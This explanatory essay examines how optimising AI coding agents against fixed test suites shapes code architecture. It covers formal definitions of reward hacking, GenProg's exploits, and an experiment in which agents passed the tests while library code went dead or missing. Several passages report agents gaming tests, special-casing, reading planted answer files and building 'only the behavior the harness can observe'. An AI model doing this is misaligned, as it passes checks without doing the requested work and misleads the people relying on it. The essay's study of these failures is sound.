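# How optimising AI-written code against a fixed test suite affects its architecture

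## What is a test loop, and what can tests not see?

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and work through a task over many steps. Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode are examples. Programmers now have agents write whole pieces of software, and usually guide them with an automated test suite, a collection of small programs that each run part of the software and check the result. The agent edits the code, runs the suite, reads which tests failed and edits again until the tests pass.

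Agents produce code faster than people can read it. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue in *SpecBench*, a benchmark of 30 programming tasks, that once the code outgrows what a developer can review, the test suite becomes the only oversight. But a test suite checks what a program does, not its architecture, meaning its parts, what they share and how they depend on one another. The architecture may not affect the program's output today, but it may matter a great deal to whoever has to change the program next year. Researchers have only recently begun to measure what happens to architecture when an agent works towards a fixed set of tests.

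### One turn of the loop

Suppose a small shop program ignores sales tax, and a programmer asks an agent to add it for Germany, France and Italy. One test might create an order of 100 euros for a German address, have the program calculate the total and assert that the total is 119 euros. An assertion is a condition that must hold at that point in the test, or the test fails.

The agent reads the request and the relevant files, changes the function that adds up an order, and runs the suite. A test fails because the function returned 100.00 instead of 119.00. The test output goes into the model's context, the text from which it produces its next step. The model traces the failure to its new code, which never runs for orders without a discount, then rewrites the line and runs the suite again. Now the German test passes but an older test of discount codes fails, so the agent edits the code again.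 This cycle, called the test loop, ends when every test passes, when the agent judges the work finished, or when the time or money runs out.

A test can steer an agent even if the agent never sees the test's source code. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) let some agents run 222 tests but showed them only each test's name and whether it passed. These still count as visible tests, because the agent gets their results while it works. Held-out tests are used only to judge the finished program, and the agent never learns their results. Each SpecBench task has visible tests that exercise one feature at a time and held-out tests that combine the same features.

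Held-out tests keep their value only while no information from them reaches the process that writes the code. Research in *adaptive data analysis*, a branch of statistics, showed years ago that an analyst who keeps consulting the same reserved data while adjusting a model destroys the guarantee that data gave. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) applies this to programming, where the language model's search takes the analyst's place and the overfitting ends up in the code.

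An agent session ends when the model decides it is done or its context fills up, so many users wrap the agent in an outer loop that starts it again. The simplest is the Ralph loop, which the programmer Geoffrey Huntley described in July 2025. A one-line script gives the agent a prompt, waits for it to stop and gives it the same prompt again, indefinitely. Each session begins with an empty context and the files as the last session left them, so a design idea survives only if the code or a note in the files makes it plain. Zhao and colleagues use a version with a fixed number of steps, in which each step refines the previous program and the last program is the result. More elaborate outer loops keep several candidate programs and continue from the one with the best visible score.

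### What a finite suite leaves open

A test checks a program's behaviour on one input, and there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs; at a billion tests a second, trying them all would take nearly 600 years. Programs that accept text, files or mouse clicks in any order have even more. In software testing research, an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. Ma and colleagues, drawing on a 2015 survey by Earl Barr and co-workers, describe test suites as partial oracles, which "sample behaviors rather than enumerate them".

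A program can therefore handle the sampled inputs correctly and still fail on others. At the extreme, it can check for the tested inputs and return stored answers, which is called special-casing. Held-out tests expose much of this, but they are also a finite sample. Zhao and colleagues concede that a program with equal scores on both their suites may still fail in uses that neither covers.

More tests narrow that gap but do little about architecture, as the shop program shows. Three parts of the program use tax rates: the checkout total, the tax line on the invoice, and refunds. The program could be written in two ways. In the shared-table version, all three parts look up the rates (19, 20 and 22 per cent) in one table. In the copied-rates version, each part has its own copy of the rates inside its calculations. Both reject any other country with the same error message. The two versions give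 the same answer for every order that anyone could enter, so tests that compare answers cannot distinguish them, however many tests the suite contains.

Then the shop starts selling to Spain, where the rate is 21 per cent. The programmer adds one line if the rates are in a shared table, but has to find and update three places if they were copied. If the programmer misses the refund code, the shop can charge Spanish customers but can't refund them. The old tests still pass because none of them covers Spain. Three copies are a nuisance, but a large program contains hundreds of facts and rules that several parts need, and the programmer has to choose whether to share or copy each one.

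Some tests constrain structure a little. A unit test, which calls one internal function directly, requires that function to exist under that name. Separate tools can also measure the length of functions or forbid one part of a program from depending on another. But a behavioural test typically exercises the program from outside, and Ma and colleagues showed that such tests can miss structural problems. They asked for a reusable library, and in several of the finished projects they replaced parts of the library with code that does nothing. The scores did not change, because the tests were exercising a second copy of the behaviour outside the library.

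### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that people want but find hard to measure. The share of visible tests a program passes is a proxy for whether it works and whether its owners can go on developing it. This proxy can be fairly accurate as long as nobody optimises it. Among programs written without sight of the tests, the one that passes more of them is probably better. Selecting programs for their score makes the score a less accurate proxy. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in 1975. Its usual wording, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

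Program repair provided a clear example of what tests can miss before language models wrote code. GenProg is a system that repairs faulty programs by imitating evolution. It makes many altered copies of a program, scores each by the number of tests it passes, and creates the next generation from the copies with the best scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2020), a collection of first-hand anecdotes, reports that MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

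In another experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, and because of how the scoring code handled missing files, it and all its competitors received perfect marks. In *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the earlier collection, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that game the signal they optimise from systems that break a constraint their designers took for granted. They allow that their categories overlap, but the empty list would fall under the first and the deleted files under the second.

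The problems in the GenProg episodes were all fixable. A test that the output contains the same numbers as the input rejects the empty list, and Lehman and colleagues report that better scoring rules, or bans on certain behaviour, eventually produced real repairs. By contrast, no further assertion about outputs would distinguish the two shop programs.

### What counts as reward hacking

Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training in which a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good ones. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare policies, a policy being a rule that determines what a system does in each situation. Let T(π) be the true reward that policy π earns on average and P(π) the reward it earns under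 the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

T(π) > T(π′) and P(π) < P(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy score but lowers the true objective. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its score cannot lower the true objective.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but a plan with a higher score never leaves fewer rooms clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything left out is worth no more in total than any single thing the proxy includes.

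A test suite does not measure architecture, so the shared-table and copied-rates versions of the shop program tie on pass rate. The pass rate can rank versions in the opposite order from an owner's preference when one passes more tests but has worse structure. Suppose the shared-table version still fails one test in a hundred, because of an odd rounding rule for invoices, and the copied-rates version passes them all. The pass rate then ranks the copied-rates version higher, but an owner who plans to sell in twenty more countries may well prefer the shared-table version. For that owner, the pass rate would be a hackable proxy.

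The definition carries over to a test loop fairly easily, because Skalse and colleagues take optimising to mean any search that produces a sequence of candidates and tends towards higher proxy scores, even if it never finds the best one. They also prove that unhackability is a very demanding condition. Suppose the true reward and the proxy agree on the best policy and the worst, but a third policy lies 70 per cent of the way up by the true reward and 50 per cent of the way up by the proxy. A mixture that follows the best policy with probability 0.6 and the worst otherwise lies 60 per cent of the way up by both measures. It therefore falls below the third policy on the true reward and above it on the proxy, and this reversal makes the proxy hackable. If a system may randomise freely, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that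 score every policy the same. For a finite list of policies, less trivial unhackable proxies always exist, but nothing ensures that a given test suite is one of them.

Skalse and colleagues themselves call the definition arguably too strict. One reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, however unlikely a search is to find it, so a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by its results. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some baseline policy, and hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the baseline. Suppose the test loop raises an agent's held-out pass rate from 40 to 60 per cent and its visible pass rate to 100. If held-out tests stand for the true goal, the agent has improved on its baseline, so this is not reward hacking under the 2024 definition.

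Zhao and colleagues would still count it as reward hacking, because they count any positive validation gap as such. The validation gap is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests. They present this measure as a direct application of the formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, but it doesn't fully match that definition. If the held-out pass rate were always half the visible one, every program that passed any visible tests would show a gap, even though every rise in the visible pass rate would reflect a real improvement.

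Authors also disagree about whether "reward hacking" means exploiting a faulty proxy or knowingly cheating. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, treats passing unit tests as a proxy for working code and applies the term to any undesirable strategy that scores highly without being the intended behaviour. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluator METR, uses the term in a sense closer to cheating. It describes systems that exploit bugs in the scoring code or subvert the task set-up, and that show awareness that users do not want this.

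Ma and colleagues don't call their own results "hacking". Their suite was fair, since a correct program passes all 222 tests, and the agents had no leak to exploit. They use "building to the test" for agents that passed the suite without using the requested library. SpecBench does use the term "hacking", but its suites are fair in the same sense, since every task comes with a reference program that passes both. The two groups are describing closely related failures under different names. The choice of name matters mainly because it affects how people respond. "Hacking" suggests a loophole to close, and a fair suite that doesn't test architecture has none.

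### Search and training

Optimisation against tests can happen while an agent works or during the model's training. An agent at work searches for code that passes the tests. Only the code changes, while the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) stay fixed. In training, developers have a model attempt many programming tasks, reward it when tests pass, and adjust the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The model carries what it learns in training into every later task.

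*COBALT* (2026), which studies models that write code over several rounds of feedback, makes the same distinction. It treats reward hacking as mostly a training problem, though researchers have begun to observe it at work time too. Some of the tests in its experiments were incorrect. The models could change only their own code, not the tests, so the right response was to keep a correct program even though it failed. Even recent models changed their code to fit the false feedback in a considerable number of cases.

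GenProg had no weights to train, so its tricks came from search alone. Zhao and colleagues also trained nothing, so the programs they examined came from the loop and not from a change in the model during the experiment. The loop's effect is harder to isolate than with GenProg, however, because a language model already has habits from its developers' training. The LessWrong post *confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes the term "misspecified-reward exploitation" for cases where training reinforces behaviour that the developers did not want, and "task gaming" for cases where a model cheats on the task in front of it.

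These often go together. METR takes cheating on its evaluations as evidence that models learned to cheat in training. The post objects that the cheating could have other causes, such as a persistence that the model learned from sound training and carries too far. The distinction matters in practice to someone running a test loop, who can change the tests, the stopping rule or how the loop picks between versions, but has no access to the model's weights. A habit from training will still be there when the next session starts.

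## How does selecting for passing tests change the code?

When the model's weights are fixed, a test loop changes a program by selecting which edits to keep, and each new edit builds on the code kept so far. The final program can differ considerably from what the model would have written in a single attempt, even though the tests do not measure architecture. The difference should be largest on tasks that are hard for the model.

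### From first draft to surviving code

A model's first draft usually resembles code that people write, because its developers trained it on such code. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article from the consultancy Thoughtworks, reports Ivett Ördög's theory that models have mostly seen finished functions next to descriptions of them, and have rarely seen the steps by which a programmer got there. If so, a model can draw on many complete designs when it writes a whole feature at once, but on far fewer examples when it patches code test by test.

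The agent then keeps an edit that passes the tests and repairs or drops one that fails. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a tree in which every node is a complete codebase, and an agent makes each child by editing its parent. AIDE, one of the outer loops they tested, extends the most promising node. The agent sees the path that led to that node but none of the other branches, so a cleaner design that scored slightly lower on another branch has no influence on later edits.

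Later edits have to fit the code that passed the tests. New code calls existing functions and uses existing data, and rewriting either could break passing tests. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, is based on the idea that an agent should have to work with the architecture it chose. Shortcuts can also persist through the model's context. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row and planted each answer in a hidden file. Three models sometimes read the file, often only after several games, and a model that had read it once almost always did so again. A shortcut in a codebase should last even longer, because the code remains after the context is cleared.

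Architecture affects which programs survive selection only by changing how likely they are to pass the tests. Suppose a model writes the shared-table and copied-rates versions of the shop program equally often, and makes a mistake in 5 per cent of the tables or copies it writes. The shared-table version passes 95 per cent of the time. The copied-rates version needs three correct copies, so it passes 0.95³, or 86 per cent, of the time. Among the programs that pass at the first attempt, 53 per cent therefore use the shared table. This small advantage disappears once the agent repairs the mistakes that the tests reveal.

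In an experiment in simulated evolution, selecting only for correct answers similarly failed to favour good structure. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved small neural networks with four inputs from each half of a simulated retina. Each network had to report whether both halves contained certain patterns, so a sensible design would process each half separately and then combine the answers. None of the 50 runs produced a network that separated the halves when only correct answers counted, but 56 per cent did when connections were also penalised.

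Clune and colleagues found networks with perfect scores at every level of modularity, which helps explain why selection on the score alone did not favour modular networks. The lack of modularity slowed adaptation to a new task. When the task changed to detecting whether *either* half contained a pattern, networks that had evolved under the penalty adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others. Evolution started from random networks, whereas a language model starts from human-like code, so AI-written programs need not turn out so tangled. But the experiment shows that selection for performance can fail to produce modularity even where modularity would help.

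### How much selection can change the mix

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how selection can make a rare kind of program common. Suppose 95 per cent of a model's attempts use a general design and 5 per cent special-case the tests. On a hard task, the general design passes with probability 0.02, because the model usually gets something wrong, and special-casing passes with probability 0.6. The share of special-casing among passing attempts is

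(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.6) = 0.030 / 0.049 ≈ 61%.

On an easier task, where the model has the same tendencies but the general design passes with probability 0.8, the share is 0.030/0.790, or about 4 per cent.

Among all attempts, the odds of special-casing are 1 to 19. Selecting for passing tests multiplies those odds by the ratio of special-casing's pass probability to the general design's, which is 30 on the hard task and 0.75 on the easier one. Special-casing therefore makes up most of the programs that pass whenever that ratio exceeds 19.

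Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats, to quantify how far selection has moved a model from its usual output. If a loop takes the first attempt that passes, the divergence is −ln P(pass). OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* notes this for any rule of this form, and *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) gives the derivation. Filtering removes the failing outputs and multiplies the probability of every passing one by the same factor, 1/P(pass). The divergence is the natural logarithm of that factor. It is about 3.0 nats on the hard task and 0.24 on the easier one, so selection makes a given passing program about 20 times as likely on the first and 1.3 times as likely on the second.

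A large shift is not necessarily harmful, because the damage depends on which programs can pass besides those with the general design. If the model never wrote special cases for the tests, the hard task would produce an even larger shift (−ln 0.02, or 3.9 nats), but every program that passed would have the general design.

In two experiments, models chose shortcuts more often when tasks were harder. Roth and colleagues made three games harder in five steps, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and most models used the planted shortcuts more often as difficulty rose. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on twenty coding tasks and found that more models tended to attempt shortcuts on tasks at the edge of what they could solve. The calculation leaves out this increase. If failure led the model to special-case 20 per cent of the time instead of 5, special-casing would make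 up 88 per cent of passing programs on the hard task.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) found the opposite pattern. It measured the kind of share used in the calculation, cheating programs among those that passed the visible tests, and found that it was lower on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval problems. Its explanation is that the harder problems also made cheating harder. That is consistent with the calculation, in which difficulty affects the share only if it changes the ratio of the pass probabilities.

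Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write many solutions to short programming problems, then ran a more thorough test suite on solutions that had passed the standard tests. The share of these that failed the thorough suite grew with the number of attempts allowed, even though each attempt was independent of the last. The share grew because the models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts went to the hard ones, where wrong programs made up more of the passes.

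The same thing happens with the invented numbers. With 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, one attempt at each produces about 84 passing programs, of which 7 per cent special-case the tests. If the loop repeats until every task passes, that share rises to 33 per cent.

Most of the wrong programs that Stroebl and colleagues examined by hand contained ordinary errors, such as mishandling an empty list, and passed the standard tests without special-casing anything. Wrong programs that passed these tests were also less readable than correct ones. They less often followed prompts that asked for a particular naming style or a limit on length. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that the same holds for simplicity and modularity, which they did not measure.

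A test loop differs from this kind of resampling because the agent reads its failures and learns from them. Fixing real faults can make the general design more likely to pass. If its chance of passing rose from 0.02 to 0.2, special-casing would fall from 61 to 14 per cent of passing programs. But feedback can also help special-casing, by showing which cases the agent has yet to cover. The 5 per cent starting figure also depends on the model. *Coding or Cheating?* concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users reported in early ones. If a model special-cased only one attempt in a thousand, special-casing would account for about 3 per cent of passing programs on the hard task.

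### One branch at a time

Even a model that never special-cases can end up with poorly organised code. Suppose the shop offers 5 per cent off orders of 100 euros or more, 5 per cent off for members and 10 per cent off with the code SPRING. The written request says that discounts add up. The agent works through four tests and fixes one failure at a time:

- An order of 200 euros should cost 190.
- A member's order of 50 euros should cost 47.50.
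- A member's order of 200 euros should cost 180.
- An order of 50 euros with SPRING should cost 45.

The agent adds a branch for large orders and then one for members. The 180-euro test still fails, because the program applies the large-order discount and returns before it checks membership. The agent puts a branch for members' large orders at the top, and later puts the SPRING branch above that:

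```python
def price(total, member, code):
    if code == "SPRING":
        return total * 0.90
    if member and total >= 100:
        return total * 0.90
    if total >= 100:
        return total * 0.95
    if member:
        return total * 0.95
    return total
```

All four tests pass. Each branch is a fair response to the test that prompted it, and none of them stores the answer to a particular order. Nobody has cheated. But a member who spends 200 euros with SPRING pays 180 instead of 160, because nothing in the function adds discounts together. A version that follows the written rule does so in fewer lines:

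```python
def price(total, member, code):
    percent = 0
    if total >= 100:
        percent += 5
    if member:
        percent += 5
    if code == "SPRING":
        percent += 10
    return total * (100 - percent) / 100
```

Each new discount adds one condition to this version. If the other version has a separate branch for each combination of discounts, it needs 2ᵏ − 1 branches for *k* discounts, which is 7 for three discounts and 1,023 for ten. But adding a branch was the safer edit at every step, because it didn't change the code that the passing tests relied on.

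Zhao and colleagues use the term "feature isolation" for the large-scale version of this, in which an agent builds features as separate pieces that each pass their own test but fail when combined. They say it emerges naturally when an agent optimises for passing checks of single features, and they distinguish it from deliberate exploits.

Code written to pass one test can be hard to extend to the next, a problem programmers knew before they had AI agents. In test-driven development (TDD), the programmer writes one failing test, adds just enough code to pass it, tidies up and repeats. Martin (2013), in *The Transformation Priority Premise*, demonstrates the problem with a function that breaks text into lines of limited width. An early test has two words that need a line each, and he passes it by turning every space into a line break. In the next test, two of three words fit on one line. No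 small edit to the existing code will pass it, so he goes back and tries a different approach.

The Thoughtworks article describes a small trial of TDD with agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved programming tasks with and without TDD instructions, and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the solutions without knowing which had used TDD. On the small and medium tasks, the solutions written without TDD usually took the top two places. Opus then read the session logs and found that Sonnet had worked out a full design before writing any code in those runs. In the TDD runs, the design came from many small local decisions and tended to keep the shape set by the first test.

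When the prompt included a stronger instruction to review the design, one TDD solution ranked first but another ranked last. There were only five batches, and a language model supplied both the rankings and the explanation. The agents also wrote their own tests instead of working against a fixed suite.

The trial also suggests that agents won't always write the branching discount function. Its agents often wrote more than the current test required because they could see the full requirements. An agent that has just read "discounts add up" may well write the adding version immediately. The branching version is more likely when the rule is deep in a long specification, or when the agent starts a new session with only the code and a failing test.

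### Why combinations escape

No test used SPRING together with another discount, and the number of untested combinations like this grows quickly as a program gets larger. A program with 40 features needs 40 tests to try each feature once, but those features form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Doubling the features to 80 doubles the single-feature tests and roughly quadruples the pairs, to 3,160. Validation gaps tend to be larger in larger programs, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the internal connections multiply much faster than the tests of individual features.

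However, one test can exercise many pairs at once, so covering 780 pairs takes fewer than 780 tests. For features that are simply on or off, the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, according to NIST, the US standards agency. In an example from LogiGear Magazine, 13 tests cover every combination of any three of ten on/off settings, while testing every combination of all ten would take 1,024. Features such as those of a database are harder to cover because two of them can interact in many ways. Still, a suite can include plenty of combinations with modest effort. Combinations go untested when the suite's author tests one feature at a time, and even thousands of such tests may never use two features together.

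NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, and that progressively fewer failures involve three or more. Testing every pair of factors is therefore useful but not enough. When an agent revises code until it passes the visible tests, a larger share of the remaining failures probably comes from combinations of features, because the agent has already repaired the single-feature faults that those tests reveal.

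The architecture determines how many pairs of discounts need their own code. Ten discounts form 45 pairs. The adding version handles all of them with the same final line, while the branching version needs code for each pair, which adds another place to make a mistake.

### The case that tests favour general code

Advocates of test-driven development (TDD) have long argued the opposite, that tests make code more general. Martin taught students who would pass a series of tests for prime factors by adding a branch for each number tested. He gave them a rule: "As the tests get more specific, the code gets more generic." Every new number needs another branch, whereas a general solution soon stops needing changes. In his own solution, Martin passed the test for 8 by changing an "if" to a "while" instead of adding another branch.

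Kent Beck makes the same case in *Why TDD Doesn't Lead to Dumb Code* with the factorial function, which multiplies a whole number by all the smaller ones down to 1. A programmer can pass the tests for 1 and 2 by returning 1 and 2. The 2 can be written as 2 × 1, where the first factor is the input and the second is the factorial of the number below it. Rewriting the code in those terms gives a function that works for every positive whole number, so later tests pass without further edits.

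Suppose a special-casing program must handle each test separately and gets each one right with probability 0.99. With 50 tests, it passes them all with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6, the figure used earlier for the hard task. With 500 varied tests, that probability falls below 0.007. A correct general rule passes 500 tests as easily as 50, so if the general design still passes with probability 0.02, special-casing programs fall from 61 per cent of passing programs to under 2 per cent.

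This argument depends on special cases being laborious or error-prone. If the agent gets each case right with probability 0.999, the chance of passing 500 tests is back to 0.6 and the general rule's advantage disappears. A loop that reports each failure has a similar effect, because the agent can correct the cases one by one. Beck says boredom stops him from copying endlessly, and that by the fourth case he is certain to generalise. Bryan Cantrill argues in *The peril of laziness lost* (2026) that language models lack this restraint. He writes that people build simple abstractions partly to save their own future time, while work is no burden to a model.

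An agent's steps, context and budget are limited, but those limits allow far more repetition than a person would tolerate. On SpecBench's C compiler task, one agent produced a 2,900-line lookup table instead of a compiler.

Beck says code stays full of special cases when there are too few tests to expose a naive assumption, or when the programmer does not yet see how to generalise. The same conditions should determine what a model writes in a test loop. It will probably write general code if many varied tests bear on the same rule and it is capable of finding that rule. Separate branches are more likely when each feature has only a test or two, when the general design is at the edge of the model's ability, or when extra code has almost no downside for the model.

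*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* treats a proxy score as true value plus error, and finds that selecting for high scores favours whichever of the two varies more between candidates. Selecting on tests therefore improves the programs if they differ mainly in how well they implement the rule, but selects for fit to the particular tests if they differ mainly in that fit.

When Zhao and colleagues added combined-feature tests to the visible suites, the validation gap fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on the SQL database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task. They conclude that richer tests help when the agent could already build the combinations and only needed tests to prompt it, but can make the result worse when the combinations are difficult to build.

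Varied tests favour a general rule over a list of cases, but they put little pressure on a program to keep that rule in one place, as the copied-rates version of the shop program showed. Research on simulated evolution suggests that changing the goal can create that pressure. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), a review, reports that fixed goals led to non-modular structures, while a series of goals with shared sub-goals led to modular ones, and goals that changed at random did not. Adding Spain to the shop resembles moving to a new goal that shares sub-goals with the old one, but a fixed test suite never includes such a change.

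## What happens to a requested library when the agent can run the tests?

A fixed test suite also doesn't specify where in a program the tested behaviour must be implemented. This may matter little to a customer who orders a finished application, but it matters a great deal to one who orders a library, which other programs import and build on. In June 2026 Ma and colleagues, at Microsoft, asked agents for a library and checked whether it contained the behaviour that passed the tests. In more than half of the runs where tests were available, some of that behaviour was implemented outside the library.

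### The task and the three conditions

The agents had to rebuild the data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface parts for products such as Teams. The original is about 5,800 lines of code for React, a framework for building web interfaces, and the new version had to work in Angular, another such framework. Users can sort the table by clicking a column header, select rows, resize columns by dragging their edges, and move between cells with the arrow keys. The brief required a production-grade library of standalone, reusable parts and explicitly ruled out a monolithic demo. Where the brief was unclear, the React code was the standard for correctness.

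The agents were two configurations of GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each attempted the task three times under each of three conditions, which makes 18 runs:

- **No tests.** The prompt told the agent to check its own work and to stop when it believed the library was complete and correct.
- **Tests with a warning.** The agent could also run 222 tests, which the prompt told it to use "as a development aid, not as the goal".
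- **Tests without the warning.** The prompt told the agent to run the tests, fix whatever failed and run them again. It could stop when the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

Every run used the same brief. None crashed or hit a time limit, so each agent handed over a product it had decided was finished.

### Why the tests need a demo

The tests use Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser. One test clicks a column header and checks that the rows change order, and another hovers over a row and checks that its checkbox appears. A library displays nothing for Playwright to click until an application imports it and gives it data, so developers of interface libraries write small demo applications. They often use Storybook, which displays one component at a time in saved variations called stories. One story for the table might show sortable columns, and another might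 show rows with checkboxes.

To use the tests, an agent therefore had to write a demo as well as the library. In a sound design, the demo only supplies some rows, passes each click to the library and displays the result. But a demo can also contain its own sorting code and never call the library's. The test still passes, because the rows change order either way.

The agents without tests left no demo that the suite could drive, so Ma and colleagues wrote one for each of those six libraries afterwards. They then noticed that one of these demos had the fault they were studying, because it supplied keyboard navigation that the library lacked. When they removed the extra code, the score fell from 170 to 148.

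### Finding dead code

Ma and colleagues audited four parts of the table in the 12 runs where tests were available: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. Each part has to keep track of something, such as which rows the user has selected, and a reusable library should do that for the applications that import it. For each part, they located the library's code and counted the places where the demo used it. They then gave one of three verdicts, which amount to the following:

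- **In use:** the library contains the code and the demo calls it.
- **Dead:** the library contains the code, but the demo never calls it and does the same job itself.
- **Missing:** the library has no code for this part, or only the visible surface. In one Claude run, the library drew the handle for resizing a column and reported how far the user had dragged it, but only the demo worked out the new width.

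Counting references in source code can miss a connection or find a false one. Ma and colleagues therefore checked the verdicts with an ablation, which disables one component to see what depends on it. They replaced a library function with one that does nothing and reran the tests for that part of the table.

In one Claude run, the demo set column widths with a library function, and disabling that function made 12 of the 29 resizing tests fail. In one GPT run, the library had a similar function, but the demo used its own, which added the drag distance to the current width and enforced a minimum width. All 29 tests still passed when the library's function was disabled.

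The audit identified 12 dead parts across the runs, and disabling them never changed a score. When Ma and colleagues disabled three parts that were in use, tests failed each time. This is solid evidence that the 12 parts are dead, but "dead" means only that the demo doesn't use them. Ma and colleagues wrote new demos for the libraries from the runs without tests but not for these, so it is unknown how well the dead code would work for a customer who imported it. The 222 tests never exercised it, and the agents left no unit tests of their own.

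### Full marks, with and without a library

Without tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 of the 222 tests (67 to 85 per cent). All six libraries had code for selection, sorting and resizing, and five had code for keyboard navigation. The 11 runs that used the tests passed 221 or 222 of them. But in 7 of the 12 runs with tests available, the code for at least one of these four features was dead or missing.

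| Condition | Measure | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Tests passed when scored afterwards | 165, 177, 189 | 148, 166, 173 |
| Tests with a warning | Runs with a dead or missing part | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests without the warning | Runs with a dead or missing part | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

One GPT run delivered no library, only a single 1,758-line file that passed all 222 tests. A team that wanted the table in another application would have to extract it from that file. Another GPT run delivered a 727-line library that could draw a table but kept no record of selected rows, sort order or column widths. Early in that run, the agent wrote that it was checking the stories so as to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", where "harness" means the test set-up.

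The only run that left the tests alone was a GPT run with the warning. It took about nine minutes and produced a library but no demo. Ma and colleagues wrote a thin demo for the library, which then passed 161 of the 222 tests, with all four parts in the library. Someone who had ordered a library would surely prefer this one to the single file that passed every test. The test scores rank the two runs the other way round, and Skalse and colleagues use this kind of reversal to define a hackable proxy, even though the suite was fair.

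That agent never ran the tests, so its library does not show that an agent can use a test suite and still build what the customer asked for. Four of the six Claude runs do show this, because they passed all 222 tests with all four parts of the library in use. None of the runs without tests came close to that result. These four runs matter as much as the failures to anyone deciding whether to give an agent runnable tests.

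The amount of dead code also varied by feature. Selection was dead in five runs, sorting in four, resizing in three and keyboard navigation in none. Ma and colleagues suspect that the original React code's structure influenced which parts the agents moved into the demo. Navigation may also have been the easiest part to connect, because a developer using Angular can attach such behaviour to part of a page by adding an attribute to the template. At least one GPT run did this.

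### Packaging and unit tests

The four successful Claude runs still lacked some of what makes a library usable by others. The three Claude runs without tests available each included a package manifest, the configuration file that the packaging tool *ng-packagr* uses to build an Angular library into a package other projects can install. Each also had 10 or 11 files of unit tests and strict type checking, which makes the compiler reject more code that confuses one kind of data with another. None of Claude's six runs with tests available included a manifest or any unit tests, and only one had strict type checking.

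Some of this loss came from the choice of tools. Without tests, Claude always set up its project with Angular's own tool, but with tests it usually chose Vite, a general-purpose build tool. GPT's set-up tool turned on strict type checking in all nine runs, whether or not the agent had tests.

The disappearance of unit tests is harder to explain by tools, because neither agent wrote any in its six runs with tests available. In one of those runs, GPT never ran the suite, so knowing that tests had been supplied may have been enough to stop it from writing its own.

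### Did the tests cause it?

Ma and colleagues rule out several other explanations. The React code settled any ambiguity in the brief, and they argue that the agents could not have memorised a matching Angular version. The suite did not steer the code into the demo, because a test name specifies what should happen on the screen but not whether the code belongs in the library or the demo. The set-up did not force any agent to run the tests, as the nine-minute run showed.

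But the runs with tests also required a demo, which gave the agents a second place to put the behaviour. Ma and colleagues answer that developers of interface libraries routinely build demos, and that a capable agent should know this. That is a fair standard for the agents, but it does not separate the effect of the tests from the effect of the demo requirement. A fourth condition, in which agents build a demo but cannot run the tests, would separate them.

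The agents with tests also tended to work for much longer. Claude took 17 to 27 minutes without tests. With them, it took 65 to 221 minutes and ran the suite 35 to 114 times. Some of the damage could come from the amount of editing, regardless of what prompted it.

An agent might also duplicate its own library out of habit. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) gave agents a series of requests in the same codebase. The agents read 83.6 per cent of the relevant existing code at the first request but only 35.4 per cent at the fifth. Showing them the complete source of earlier work barely increased reuse. An agent with this habit could write sorting code for the library and write it again for the demo, regardless of what the tests reward. In that case, the tests would have missed the duplication but not caused it. This explanation fits the dead code fairly well,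 but it fits the single-file product less well because that product contained no library to duplicate.

My numbers above also make the warning look more effective than the experiment can establish.

 

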